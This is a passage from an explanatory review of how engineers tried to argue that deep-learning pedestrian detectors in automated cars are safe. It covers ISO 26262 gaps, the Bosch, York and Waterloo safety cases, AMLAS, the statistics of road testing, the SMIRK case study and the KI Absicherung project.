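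| What engineers have | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable implementation, but no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A deep pedestrian detector lacks both. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that case, but it can score no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is 26% for verification and 52% for testing. The scoring gives equal weight to all methods with the same recommendation, so it measures how much of the standard still applies, not how safe the product is.

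They also noticed that neural networks conflict with how ISO 26262 treats failed tests. The standard accepts a very low rate of random hardware failures, but programmers can correct every software error they know about, so each failed software test needs careful assessment at every ASIL. Trained networks typically fail some of their tests, and correcting one error by retraining may introduce another.

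### The Swedish workshops

Engineers in industry were asking similar questions. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes six workshops held about once a month as part of SMILE, a project of the research institute RISE with Volvo's truck business, Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. The participants discussed the research literature and a simple example, a camera system that detects animals on the road. According to the project report *SMILE* (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017), a joint workshop with a related project, ESPLANADE, brought together 30 people from 13 partners.

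Participants kept returning to robustness, which they often understood loosely as "something you can trust". They also raised practical questions about data. A truck's camera sits higher than a car's, so a truck maker may not be able to reuse images taken from cars. On ISO 26262, they left four questions open:

- Is a neural network a software unit or a larger component?
- Can engineers treat its misclassifications as hardware failures and apply the numerical targets for hardware?
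- What does complete test coverage mean for a network?
- Which measure of accuracy belongs in the requirements?

The question about hardware failures resembles the proposal by Spanfelner and colleagues, but the analogy is imperfect because misclassifications tend to recur in the same conditions, as software bugs do. Every car with the same network is also likely to share them. A misclassification rate measured in one region or season may therefore be misleading in another.

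To see whether others shared these concerns, Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, 20 of them in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found it particularly hard to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. Respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution. The researchers recruited them through their own network and LinkedIn, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey is better evidence of what worried safety engineers than of which solutions work.

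The workshop participants favoured a "safety cage", which monitors the network's input and hands control to software without machine learning if an image looks too unlike the training data. Englund and colleagues hoped to develop the network under ordinary quality management and assign the higher ASIL to the cage, which would be simple enough for traditional methods. But judging whether an image is unfamiliar is itself a hard perception task, and a network can also be wrong about familiar scenes.

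Borg and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would probably take new standards rather than incremental updates to ISO 26262. Some of the same researchers also explored how to adapt the existing standard. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) proposed three critical changes, in training, model sensitivity and test case design.

### Learning itself, or any perception of an open world?

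Some of these objections would apply to a system whose every line a programmer had written.

| Objection | Does it apply to hand-written software? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can fully specify pedestrians or traffic | Yes |
| Sensors confuse harmless objects with dangerous ones | Yes |
| Drivers stop paying attention, or the car has no driver to take over | Yes |
| The training data or the reward may contain faults | No |
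| Retraining may rearrange the whole component | No |
| Assessors cannot read the implementation | Not usually, and some learned models are readable too |
| Rules for source code do not apply | Rarely, though they also fit some programming languages badly |

The car whose radar makes it brake for a drinks can needs no learned component to make that mistake. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) likewise treats sensors and software as one system, because weather and reflections can cause errors before any algorithm runs. The drinks can example also casts doubt on Salay and Czarnecki's claim that engineers can specify obstacle detection precisely. A can is literally an obstacle, but a car should not brake hard for it. To exclude cans, engineers must specify which obstacles matter, which again requires them to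 describe an open world.

Martin and colleagues describe further difficulties caused by automation. An ordinary assistance system can often reach a safe state by switching off and letting the driver take over. A fully automated car cannot rely on a driver to take over, so it must remain able to drive after a fault.

The specification problem, the most fundamental of the objections, therefore applies to perception in general, but deep learning made it harder to compensate for. Reviewers of hand-written software can at least read the rule that confuses a can with a car, predict where else it will fail and change it. When a deep network makes the same mistake, they often can't find the cause, which is why so few verification methods remain applicable in Salay and Czarnecki's scoring.

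Engineers at exida, a functional safety company, argued in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) that the standard could still accommodate machine learning. They pointed out that a trained component runs on ordinary safety-related hardware and exchanges data with ordinary software, so a project has to follow ISO 26262 anyway. A separate standard would take years to negotiate and might contradict existing ones. ISO 26262 also leaves methods such as fault injection undefined, so they thought separate guidance could cover the details of machine learning.

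Radlak and colleagues started at the level of the whole vehicle function, while Salay and colleagues had concentrated on software units. Hazard analysis, safety goals and validation in the vehicle do not depend on how the detector was built. Radlak and colleagues assigned each additional task, such as setting requirements for the data, to a document that ISO 26262 already calls for, and illustrated this with a lane detection system.

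Radlak and colleagues also read the audit of techniques more favourably, concluding that developers could use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended ones. That is a little generous, since Salay and colleagues put the inapplicable share at about 40% whatever the degree of recommendation. But Radlak and colleagues were right that the audit did not cover how well the usable techniques catch the new kinds of fault. Black-box testing, for example, works on a network exactly as it does on code. In conventional development it supplements reviews of the code against a specification, but for a deep network it has to provide much of the evidence by itself.

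Their proposal shows a team where to record its evidence, but they left pass and fail criteria out of its scope, so a team could complete every document without knowing how many missed pedestrians would be too many.

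## How did engineers try to argue that a pedestrian detector is safe?

When a standard lists suitable techniques, a team can point to the ones it used. In 2017 no standard had such a list for deep networks, so engineers at Bosch proposed to argue from "first principles". They would start with the claim that the detector is safe enough, ask what could make it false, and collect evidence against each possibility. A team would still have to comply with ISO 26262, but compliance would be only one part of the argument. Over the next five years, researchers at Bosch, the University of York and the University of Waterloo repaired this argument several times, usually at a step that an earlier version had taken for granted.

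The claim "the detector finds children at dusk" is a good test of the engineers' work. It should hold for any car that drives itself through a town, but children are hard to detect at dusk because they are small and move abruptly, and a camera records little contrast in low light.

### The safety case of 2017

In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann used Goal Structuring Notation to outline a safety case for a network that detects objects in camera images. They chose a fairly easy kind of network, one that learns only during development, is identical in every car, and produces output that other parts of the vehicle can check. Their top-level claim, G1, is that the residual risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies is acceptable. Broken chips and coding errors need a separate argument based on ISO 26262.

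Nobody can assess G1 without knowing what the detector must do. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann recommended a contract between the detector and the rest of the vehicle, under which the detector guarantees a certain performance if certain assumptions hold. In their example, which leaves the values unspecified, the detector must locate people from a distance X1, with a sideways accuracy X2, a miss rate X3 and a false alarm rate X4.

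The values can depend on the car's speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 4 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 12 metres from 50 km/h, not counting reaction time. Detecting a child at 10 metres may be early enough at the lower speed but is too late at the higher one. For the dusk claim, a contract might require the detector to locate any child over a metre tall from 40 metres away and miss no more than one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and engineers would have to justify each one and decide whether a "miss" means one camera frame or a whole encounter with a child.

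The contract rests on three kinds of assumption:

- A1 describes the surroundings, including which objects appear and how often.
- A2 describes the input, for example that the camera's resolution is high enough to detect a person 100 metres away.
- A3 states that this type of network could meet the requirements, given the right settings and data.

A2 is already doubtful at dusk. A camera that resolves a child at noon may not do so in poor light, and training cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

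Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann then divided G1 into five sub-goals, each about one cause of insufficiency. They described a common pool of possible evidence and expected every sub-goal to need more than one kind. The table lists the kinds of evidence that best suit each sub-goal.

| Sub-goal | How it could fail at dusk | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G2: the surroundings are well defined and the training data reflect them | The data include few children in dim light | Volume of data, coverage of known critical scenes, a search for unknown ones |
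| G3: the detector copes when the world changes | New street lamps alter how children look | Checks on the road that detected objects still match the assumed mix |
| G4: the detector behaves uniformly in critical situations | It finds one child and misses another who looks almost the same | Estimates of the network's uncertainty, systematic tests |
| G5: the detector copes with differences between the training computers and the car | The car's image filter treats dark images differently | Maps of the pixels that influenced an answer, tests in the vehicle |
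| G6: the detector copes with changes to the vehicle | A cheaper lens admits less light | Repeated tests with each version of the vehicle |

G6 also requires a new version to be safe in every situation that the old version handled safely, even if the new version is better on average.

The notation and the method of dividing a claim into sub-goals came from older safety engineering. The idea of distributional shift in G3, meaning a difference between the training data and the world, came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. The sub-goals resemble the criteria that Kurd and Kelly set out in 2003, but the 2017 paper does not cite their work, so the resemblance may come from the shared notation.

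The safety case outlined an argument but included no completed evidence. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann wrote that it would need entirely new verification techniques, and that test driving alone could not show the required performance. They suggested using computer-generated images for some tests, which would suit dangerous scenes with children. But this would require assuming that a detector performs equally well on real images.

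### Does a good test result mean a good detector?

Two years later, Burton and Gauerhof examined the step from evidence to claim, together with another Bosch engineer and two York researchers. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, began with the ideal that the network's output *M*(*i*) equals the correct answer *T*(*i*) for every possible input *i*. Since nobody can fully specify *T*, they replaced it with the contract:

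for every input *i*, if *A*(*i*) then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)).

Here *A* stands for the assumptions and *G* for the guarantees. No detector keeps such a contract every time, so they required only that the probability of keeping it exceed some level, the "contract performance". Engineers cannot measure this probability over all inputs. They can only take a measurement *E* on a sample *S* and compare it with a target. The safety case therefore depends on this inference:

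if *E*(*S*) > measurement target, then P(*G* holds, given *A*) > contract performance.

For the dusk claim, *S* might be 2,000 photographs of children at dusk, and *E* the share of those children that the detector finds. The inference is that if the detector finds enough of the children in the photographs, it will also find enough of all the children it encounters at dusk. The test score alone cannot support this inference.

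Burton and colleagues identified six points in the safety argument where a team must justify confidence in it. At the vehicle level, the team must show that its assumptions are valid and that the detector's requirements are sufficient. The other four points concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results. The test data must represent real inputs and be able to reveal dangerous faults. The measured results must correlate with real performance, and the team must show that they can be extrapolated to failures with unidentified causes.

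They illustrated the difficulty with partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and looked for feature maps that respond to the lower half of the body. A feature map is a grid of numbers that shows where in an image the network has found a particular pattern. They then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich. Ten feature maps that had been active 80 to 85% of the time were now active only 5 to 25% of the time.

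Some parts of the network therefore depend on seeing legs, which a count of hits and misses would not reveal. This could matter when a child steps out from behind a parked car that hides their legs. But the experiment does not show that the network misses people whose legs are hidden. The researchers chose these feature maps because they responded to legs, and in one example the network still recognised a woman whose lower half they had covered.

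Burton and colleagues also assessed a mathematical method that proves a network's answer will not change when an image changes slightly. The proof is sound for the original images, but they found no clear way to extend it to all other images or to relate it to the failure rate on the road. They concluded that existing evaluation methods provided "evidence of only limited value" for a safety case.

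### Bosch's list of concerns

Another group at Bosch approached the problem from the engineer's side, by listing what could go wrong with a deep network. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, named nine "safety concerns". Each one either causes a functional insufficiency or makes the network's safety hard to assess:

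- The data may represent the real world poorly, the world may change, and the network's behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown.
- The labels may be poor, and the test images may be too similar to the training images.
- People cannot understand how the network reaches its answers, its stated confidence may be unreliable, and small changes to an image may upset it.
- The usual measures of performance ignore safety.

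The usual measures of a detector's performance count every missed pedestrian equally. If a car travelling at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, nothing happens, but this counts the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues worried that such measures make a detector look worse than it is. The measures can also hide dangerous failures and so make it look better. If a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and ten of them are children at dusk, missing all ten adds only 0.1 percentage points to the detector's overall miss rate.

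Adding more children at dusk to the test set creates another problem. The set is no longer a random sample of what the car will meet on the road, so the test result no longer applies there. The team can keep a separate set for difficult scenes, but Willers and colleagues pointed out that people can hardly predict which scenes will be difficult for a network, because it responds to patterns of pixels and not to "dusk" or "child".

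A reliable confidence score would help, since the car could slow down whenever the detector was unsure. But common types of network tend to be overconfident, and some can be extremely confident about images unlike anything in their training data. Developers can calibrate the scores, so that about 80% of the objects reported with 80% confidence are really there. Calibration only applies to objects the network reports, so it does not help when the network misses a pedestrian entirely.

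Willers and colleagues matched the concerns with ten kinds of mitigation, from labelling guidelines to updates after sale. For the concern that people cannot understand the network, they had only methods that partly explain its answers, and they did not expect such networks to become transparent in the foreseeable future. They also left open how much mitigation is sufficient, so a team can use the list to check for neglected problems but not to decide whether it has done enough.

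Some of the same engineers later expanded the list to fourteen concerns in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023). The new list has four groups: the open world, the data, the network and its evaluation. They wrote that concerns about the open world and about evaluation apply to any component of an automated car, whether or not it learns. They kept concerns separate from mitigations because teams can reuse a list of concerns across projects, but usually have to adapt a mitigation to each system. The revision drew on feedback from other experts, which suggests that the first list was incomplete, and no one can show that the revised list is complete.

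### York's method, stage by stage

Another team, at the University of York, turned the argument into a six-stage procedure in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Each stage ends with a GSN argument template, which engineers fill in with their own evidence. If they find a problem at a later stage, they return to an earlier one. The guidance also covers medical and other systems, but several of its examples involve pedestrians.

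| Stage | What the team does | What this could mean for a child at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Gives the detector its share of the vehicle's safety requirements | From 50 metres away, identify children on or near a crossing |
| 2. Requirements | Translates that share into measurable performance and robustness | Locate the child to within 5 pixels, in any pose and throughout a defined range of light |
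| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Collect enough images of children in dim light, taken from the height of the car's camera |
| 4. Learning | Trains several models, tests them and records why it chose one | Choose between a model that is better at noon and one that is better at dusk |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not seen, proves properties of it, or both | Search for dim scenes that defeat the detector |
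| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the vehicle, tests the whole and monitors the assumptions | Detect when the light is too poor for the detector |

The third stage, which is the most detailed, covers data. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the team must divide them into three sets. Developers train the detector on one set and test it on another. They must not see the third set, which is for verification. If they did, they could fix the detector's errors on those particular examples without making it more reliable in general.

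Most practical systems cannot achieve completeness. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign. Seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment give 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A grid for children would also need their height, clothing, posture and background. The team has to identify the empty cells and explain why they do not undermine the safety case.

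The engineers' sample requirement for lighting specifies images from all times of day and names four conditions: sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights, and urban streets with street lamps. It does not name dusk, so a team could collect plenty of images for each named condition but few from the short period when daylight is fading.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that some data are impractical to collect, such as data on a young child crossing in front of a fast car. The developers must then clearly justify the gap. They may use simulated scenes instead, but must show that the differences from reality do not matter. The safety case for the most dangerous version of the dusk claim therefore depends on a written justification or a simulator.

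The guidance is similarly cautious about proofs. Suppose a team proves that a detector's answer for one image stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the proof reveals little about how the detector performs in rain or fading light.

In the sixth stage, the team can avoid the problem, for example by assuming that the car will use its pedestrian detector only in daylight. The car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. This restriction is a legitimate way to make a safety case easier, because the detector no longer has to find children at dusk. But the driver must take over just when children are hard to see, and a car without a driver must stop or rely on something else.

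Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, their simulated emergency braking system, and counted 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. AMLAS deliberately starts from the assumption that the vehicle's engineers have given the detector the right requirements. One of its sample requirements is an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying people, but the guidance does not explain how a team would derive that figure from an acceptable number of accidents.

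### From crashes to missed frames

The Waterloo researchers who had audited ISO 26262 worked with engineers from the Japanese supplier DENSO to try to close this gap. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points to a published template that sets a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and states that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

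Their own template connects the two levels with probabilities. Engineers first list the driving situations in which errors of perception could cause a crash. For each one, they work out which sequences of errors are dangerous. The contribution of that situation to the crash risk is then at most

exposure × chance of a dangerous sequence × chance that the sequence leads to a crash.

Engineers break the middle term down further by conditions that make perception harder, such as rain or poor light, and finally relate it to errors in single frames, which they can measure in an ordinary test.

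Salay and colleagues analyzed one situation, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A laser scanner supplies ten frames per second. From physics and simulation, they found that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could be enough to cause a crash. The tracking software keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. For a crash to occur, the detector would therefore have to miss the vehicle in at least 14 of the 55 frames in the longest approach. They treated crowded scenes separately because they expected more misses there.

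| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of at least 14 misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the estimated risk is about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of it, even though their measured miss rate was lower, because the researchers had only 67 frames of them and had to allow a wide margin for error. More test data might have reduced the estimate without any change to the detector.

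Salay and colleagues assumed that junctions are 500 metres apart, that every junction has a stationary vehicle, and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. These assumptions gave an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or one crash in about 126 hours of driving at ten frames per second. The true rate may be much lower, since the assumptions are cautious, but the evidence cannot rule out a rate that no manufacturer could accept.

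The calculation makes one incautious assumption, that missed frames are independent of each other. Salay and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, where a vehicle is detected in every frame or in none, a miss rate of 5.2% per frame means the detector fails in 5.2% of approaches.

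The same problem affects the dusk claim. A child in a dark coat looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses the child in one frame will probably miss them in the next. In an example from AMLAS, a detector is right in 80% of frames and the car uses the majority result over several frames. A majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time if the errors were independent, but voting would be no better than using a single frame if the errors persisted across all five.

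Exposure at dusk is also hard to estimate. Engineers can find how long dusk lasts in weather records, but they can't simply multiply that by the average number of children near roads, because in a northern winter many children walk home from school as the light fades. The template allows for such correlations if somebody has noticed and measured them.

Engineers must also allow for situations missing from their list. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US classification that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and using the remaining 0.6% to estimate what is missing. They note that this assumes automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. A car that fails to recognise a child in plain view may not fit a classification based on human drivers' crashes.

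### Burton's causal model and the weakest step

In 2022 Burton, by then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, saw no consensus on whether such systems could meet their safety requirements. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gave two reasons. Safety engineers had described processes and arguments without setting detailed criteria for the evidence. Machine learning researchers had improved many separate measures without showing that these made a system acceptably safe.

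Burton's model traces each failure back through a chain, which it takes from older theory about dependable computers. For the dusk claim, the chain could be:

1. Cause: the training data contain few children in dim light.
2. Insufficiency: the network has not learned to recognise them reliably.
3. Error: at dusk, it misses a real child.
4. Failure: the rest of the system does not compensate, and the car does not brake.

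Engineers can interrupt the chain at any point, and Burton sorts the evidence by the point it addresses. They can measure the failure rate of the whole system directly, or investigate particular weaknesses of the network. They can also show how many errors the system catches while driving, and how changes to the data or the design remove causes of failure. Burton expected no single category to be enough for a convincing argument. Teams would repeat the cycle until the combined evidence met the acceptance criteria. Burton thought that for many applications they would succeed only by restricting where the system operates or how often it must be available.

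The model helps engineers find the weakest step in the dusk claim. They can rewrite a vague contract, and they can test whether a camera records enough detail in low light. The inference from the children in the test set to the children on the road is much harder to support, because nobody can safely collect the most dangerous scenes. Burton calls this kind of inference a "leap of faith" and says engineers should make it as small as possible.

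For many other claims, the car can catch some errors that testing did not reveal. Software can often remove false alarms by checking whether an object moves plausibly from frame to frame. Burton warns that there may be no effective check of this kind for missed objects, so the safety argument must rely more on the design and the data. Comparing the camera's output with radar or another sensor may reveal some of the missed children. The team would then be arguing that the car, rather than the camera's detector, finds children at dusk, and would need evidence that the two sensors rarely miss the same child.

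### The meetings

Engineers presented much of this work at SAFECOMP, an annual conference on computer safety, reliability and security. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann published their safety case there in 2017. In 2018, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton presented the pedestrian example that the 2019 paper reused. In 2020, Gauerhof and several York researchers presented safety requirements for detecting pedestrians at crossings, and some of the examples in AMLAS come from that work.

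SAFECOMP also hosts smaller workshops, including WAISE, which covers AI safety engineering. Burton and colleagues presented their confidence arguments at WAISE in Turku, Finland, in September 2019. Willers and colleagues published their list of concerns in the SAFECOMP workshop volume the following year.

In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon published a paper on marking the points in a safety argument that need further assurance. It appeared in the proceedings of the UK Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, which is run by the club that publishes the GSN standard. In 2019 Burton and colleagues cited the paper and adopted these "assurance claim points" from general safety engineering for use with neural networks.

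In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues from Bosch and TÜV SÜD presented their paper on insufficient models in Munich, at one of the German driver assistance conferences where car makers and suppliers met inspection companies. They proposed that engineers accept and measure the residual risk from such models, which is close to the top goal of the 2017 safety case. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann do not cite them, so the reference list gives no evidence that they borrowed the idea, although both groups included Bosch engineers.

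A small group of people did this work. In 2019 Burton listed both Bosch and York as affiliations. Burton and Gauerhof then reviewed a draft of AMLAS, along with Roger Rivett, retired from Jaguar Land Rover, Jelena Frtunikj of the self-driving company Argo AI, and reviewers from defence and health care. As a result, ideas moved quickly between industry and university, but the Bosch and York papers are not independent confirmation of one another. The Waterloo group, which worked with DENSO and presented its template at SAE's World Congress in 2022, was more separate, and it criticised the earlier safety cases for leaving out the link between crashes and detector performance.

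## How much evidence could they gather that a detector was safe?

The Waterloo template turns an acceptable crash rate into an acceptable rate of missed frames, but testers still have to show that the detector achieves it. If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves values up to about 3/*n*. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the strongest claim they can make at that confidence is a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000.

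### Hours, miles and frames

ISO 26262's hardware target at ASIL D is 10 failures per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 3/10⁻⁸ = 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years.

The same rule applies to deaths per mile. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its cars are no worse. *Certified Control* (2021) compares this with the 20 million miles that Waymo claimed at the time. Waymo has since driven much further, but the paper's other objection, that the evidence becomes invalid when developers change the code, still applies.

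It takes far more driving to show that a car is slightly safer than a human driver. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) discusses a RAND Corporation calculation for a car that is actually 20% safer. Demonstrating this would take about 5 billion miles of driving, with about 43 expected fatalities.

The 2019 paper also offers a way to need fewer miles, which is to count what engineers already know before the road test. They state a confidence *θ* that the car meets an ambitious goal, a fatality rate of *ε* per mile. The method then assumes the worst case consistent with that statement: if the car misses the goal, its rate is just above *p*, the limit they want to rule out. After *n* miles without a fatality, their confidence that the car is within the limit is

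*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

The table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence if *p* is the human rate and *ε* is a hundredth of it.

| Confidence before the road test | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The third row matches the paper's example of 69 million miles. The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior confidence, which also needs evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests counting how many similar systems, judged free of safety faults by similar methods, proved to be so after long use. Deep networks in cars had little such history.

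A video camera that records ten frames per second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, but the results from successive frames are not independent, as with the child in the dark coat. The number of independent trials is closer to the number of separate encounters, and may be smaller still if the encounters happen on the same street or during the same afternoon.

### SMIRK, an open safety case

Borg and colleagues published what they believe is the first completely open safety case for a machine learning component in driver assistance. They deliberately made the task easy by restricting the operational design domain of SMIRK, their simulated emergency braking system, to rural single-lane roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

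SMIRK's radar detects an object and estimates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. When the detector reports one, a second network, called an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the object and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned to do this only on training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike those in the training images, and SMIRK does not brake.

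This check is meant to prevent ghost braking for objects such as traffic cones. But if it rejects a real pedestrian, SMIRK does not brake for that person. Once the check rejects an object, that object stays rejected in every later frame.

All the images came from a simulator. Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures and 20 for each of five geometric shapes. They trained the detector on two men and a woman, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final verification. This was a harder test than a random split of the images, because the training images included no children. Engineers from a company that had not developed the detector ran the verification.

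| Measure on the verification images | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK's detector alone produced too many false detections. The check cut them from 330 to an acceptable 23, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to more than 2,900. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement. But their written requirement allows only 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss, and they used a limit of 3% in their results. With the check, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

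In their breakdown by type of pedestrian, the check raised the misses over all distances from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker, the only man in the verification set. The autoencoder's training data contained no work clothes, which probably explains the difference. Nearly all the additional misses were of someone whose job is on roads, but the overall miss rate within 50 metres is still less than half the permitted 7%.

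A detection counts as false if the detector's box doesn't overlap enough with the true outline. Within 80 metres, about half of the detector's false detections were pyramids, and about half were children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been correct.

The verification set contains 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scenarios that use only three human figures in total. If the detector had found the pedestrian in every image, the upper limit on its miss rate would depend on what counts as an independent trial. The limit would be about 1 in 68,000 if each image counts, about 1 in 600 if each scenario counts, and 63% if each figure counts. With only three figures, the test would give almost no evidence of how well the detector finds people in general. Even these limits assume a random sample, whereas the engineers scripted a regular grid of speeds, angles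 and distances.

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in all but two, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The system never braked for a geometric shape, and repeating the tests with slightly different values gave the same verdicts. The engineers had chosen the 25 scenarios to cover every pair of conditions, which is a good way to find faults, but 25 successes could not exclude a failure rate of 11%.

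The engineers acknowledged several limits. The simulated scenes contained only what somebody had added, so the detector was exposed to very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The check was so unreliable at close range that the engineers switched it off within 10 metres. They had not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real car, and warned that nobody should ever install SMIRK in one.

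Liability was another obstacle. The industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest responsibility, so Borg and colleagues removed most of the record of who contributed what. Manufacturers would presumably be even more cautious about publishing a safety case for a car they sell.

### KI Absicherung

A much larger project, KI Absicherung (German for "AI assurance"), ran from July 2019 to June 2022 and also used pedestrian detection as its main example. Volkswagen led it, with partners including Audi, BMW, Opel, Bosch, Continental and ZF. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* gives a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million from the German government, and 24 partners. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* gives 28 partners, which is the total when the project's three external technology partners and its management company are included.

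The partners developed pedestrian detectors and generated synthetic street scenes, including rare situations, to train and test them. They also developed methods to find and reduce the networks' weaknesses, and used the results to build a safety argument. For each weakness, machine learning developers, data engineers, testers and safety engineers were to choose a countermeasure together and agree on how to test whether it worked. The result would enter the safety argument only if it did.

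One tool let engineers plot how well a detector located each pedestrian against the person's height in pixels. Taller people were generally easier to detect, but the detector located some tall people poorly, and several of them were riding bicycles. The engineers could then test whether the detector was weak on cyclists in general.

Fraunhofer IAIS describes the outcome as an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence, which the partners would take to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800. This is the project's own assessment, and the consensus concerns method. Neither the Fraunhofer IAIS account nor the Fraunhofer IKS account gives a failure rate that a detector achieved or one that would be acceptable. Fraunhofer IKS says the argument must show the remaining risks openly if a detector cannot always meet its requirements. Researchers in the project thought a convincing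 safety case was possible, provided that designers allow for the network's errors and can measure the remaining failures with enough confidence. They left open how much residual risk society should accept.

The project also funded research on how to score detectors, including *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025).

### What other evidence can add

Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so engineers looked for other evidence that would let them make stronger safety claims from the same number of tests.

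Using two detectors can reduce the testing needed, but how much depends on how often they miss the same children. Suppose each detector misses one child in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same child only once in a million times, and engineers can support this claim by testing each detector a few thousand times. But if the second detector misses a tenth of the children that the first one misses, the joint rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found that networks performing the same vision task can make correlated errors. In some cases the correlation persisted even when the researchers kept the training data and network designs separate, or trained the networks to fail independently. *TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a British and Japanese study of autonomous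 vehicles, advises developers to estimate the correlation from experiments where possible.

Checks of data coverage show which conditions a data set contains. SMIRK's automated checks compare the colours of new images with those of existing ones, for example, and could flag a batch taken at night. They do not show how well the detector works in the conditions that are present. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the two questions. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate

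chance of an error = sum over all cells of (chance that an input falls in the cell × chance that the network gets an input in the cell wrong).

The first factor depends on how people will use the system, and the second on how the network responds to small variations. The method therefore gives more weight to errors in common situations. Dong and colleagues tried it on underwater vehicles and a ground robot. On a city street, the first factor would be hard to estimate for rare scenes, which are often the dangerous ones.

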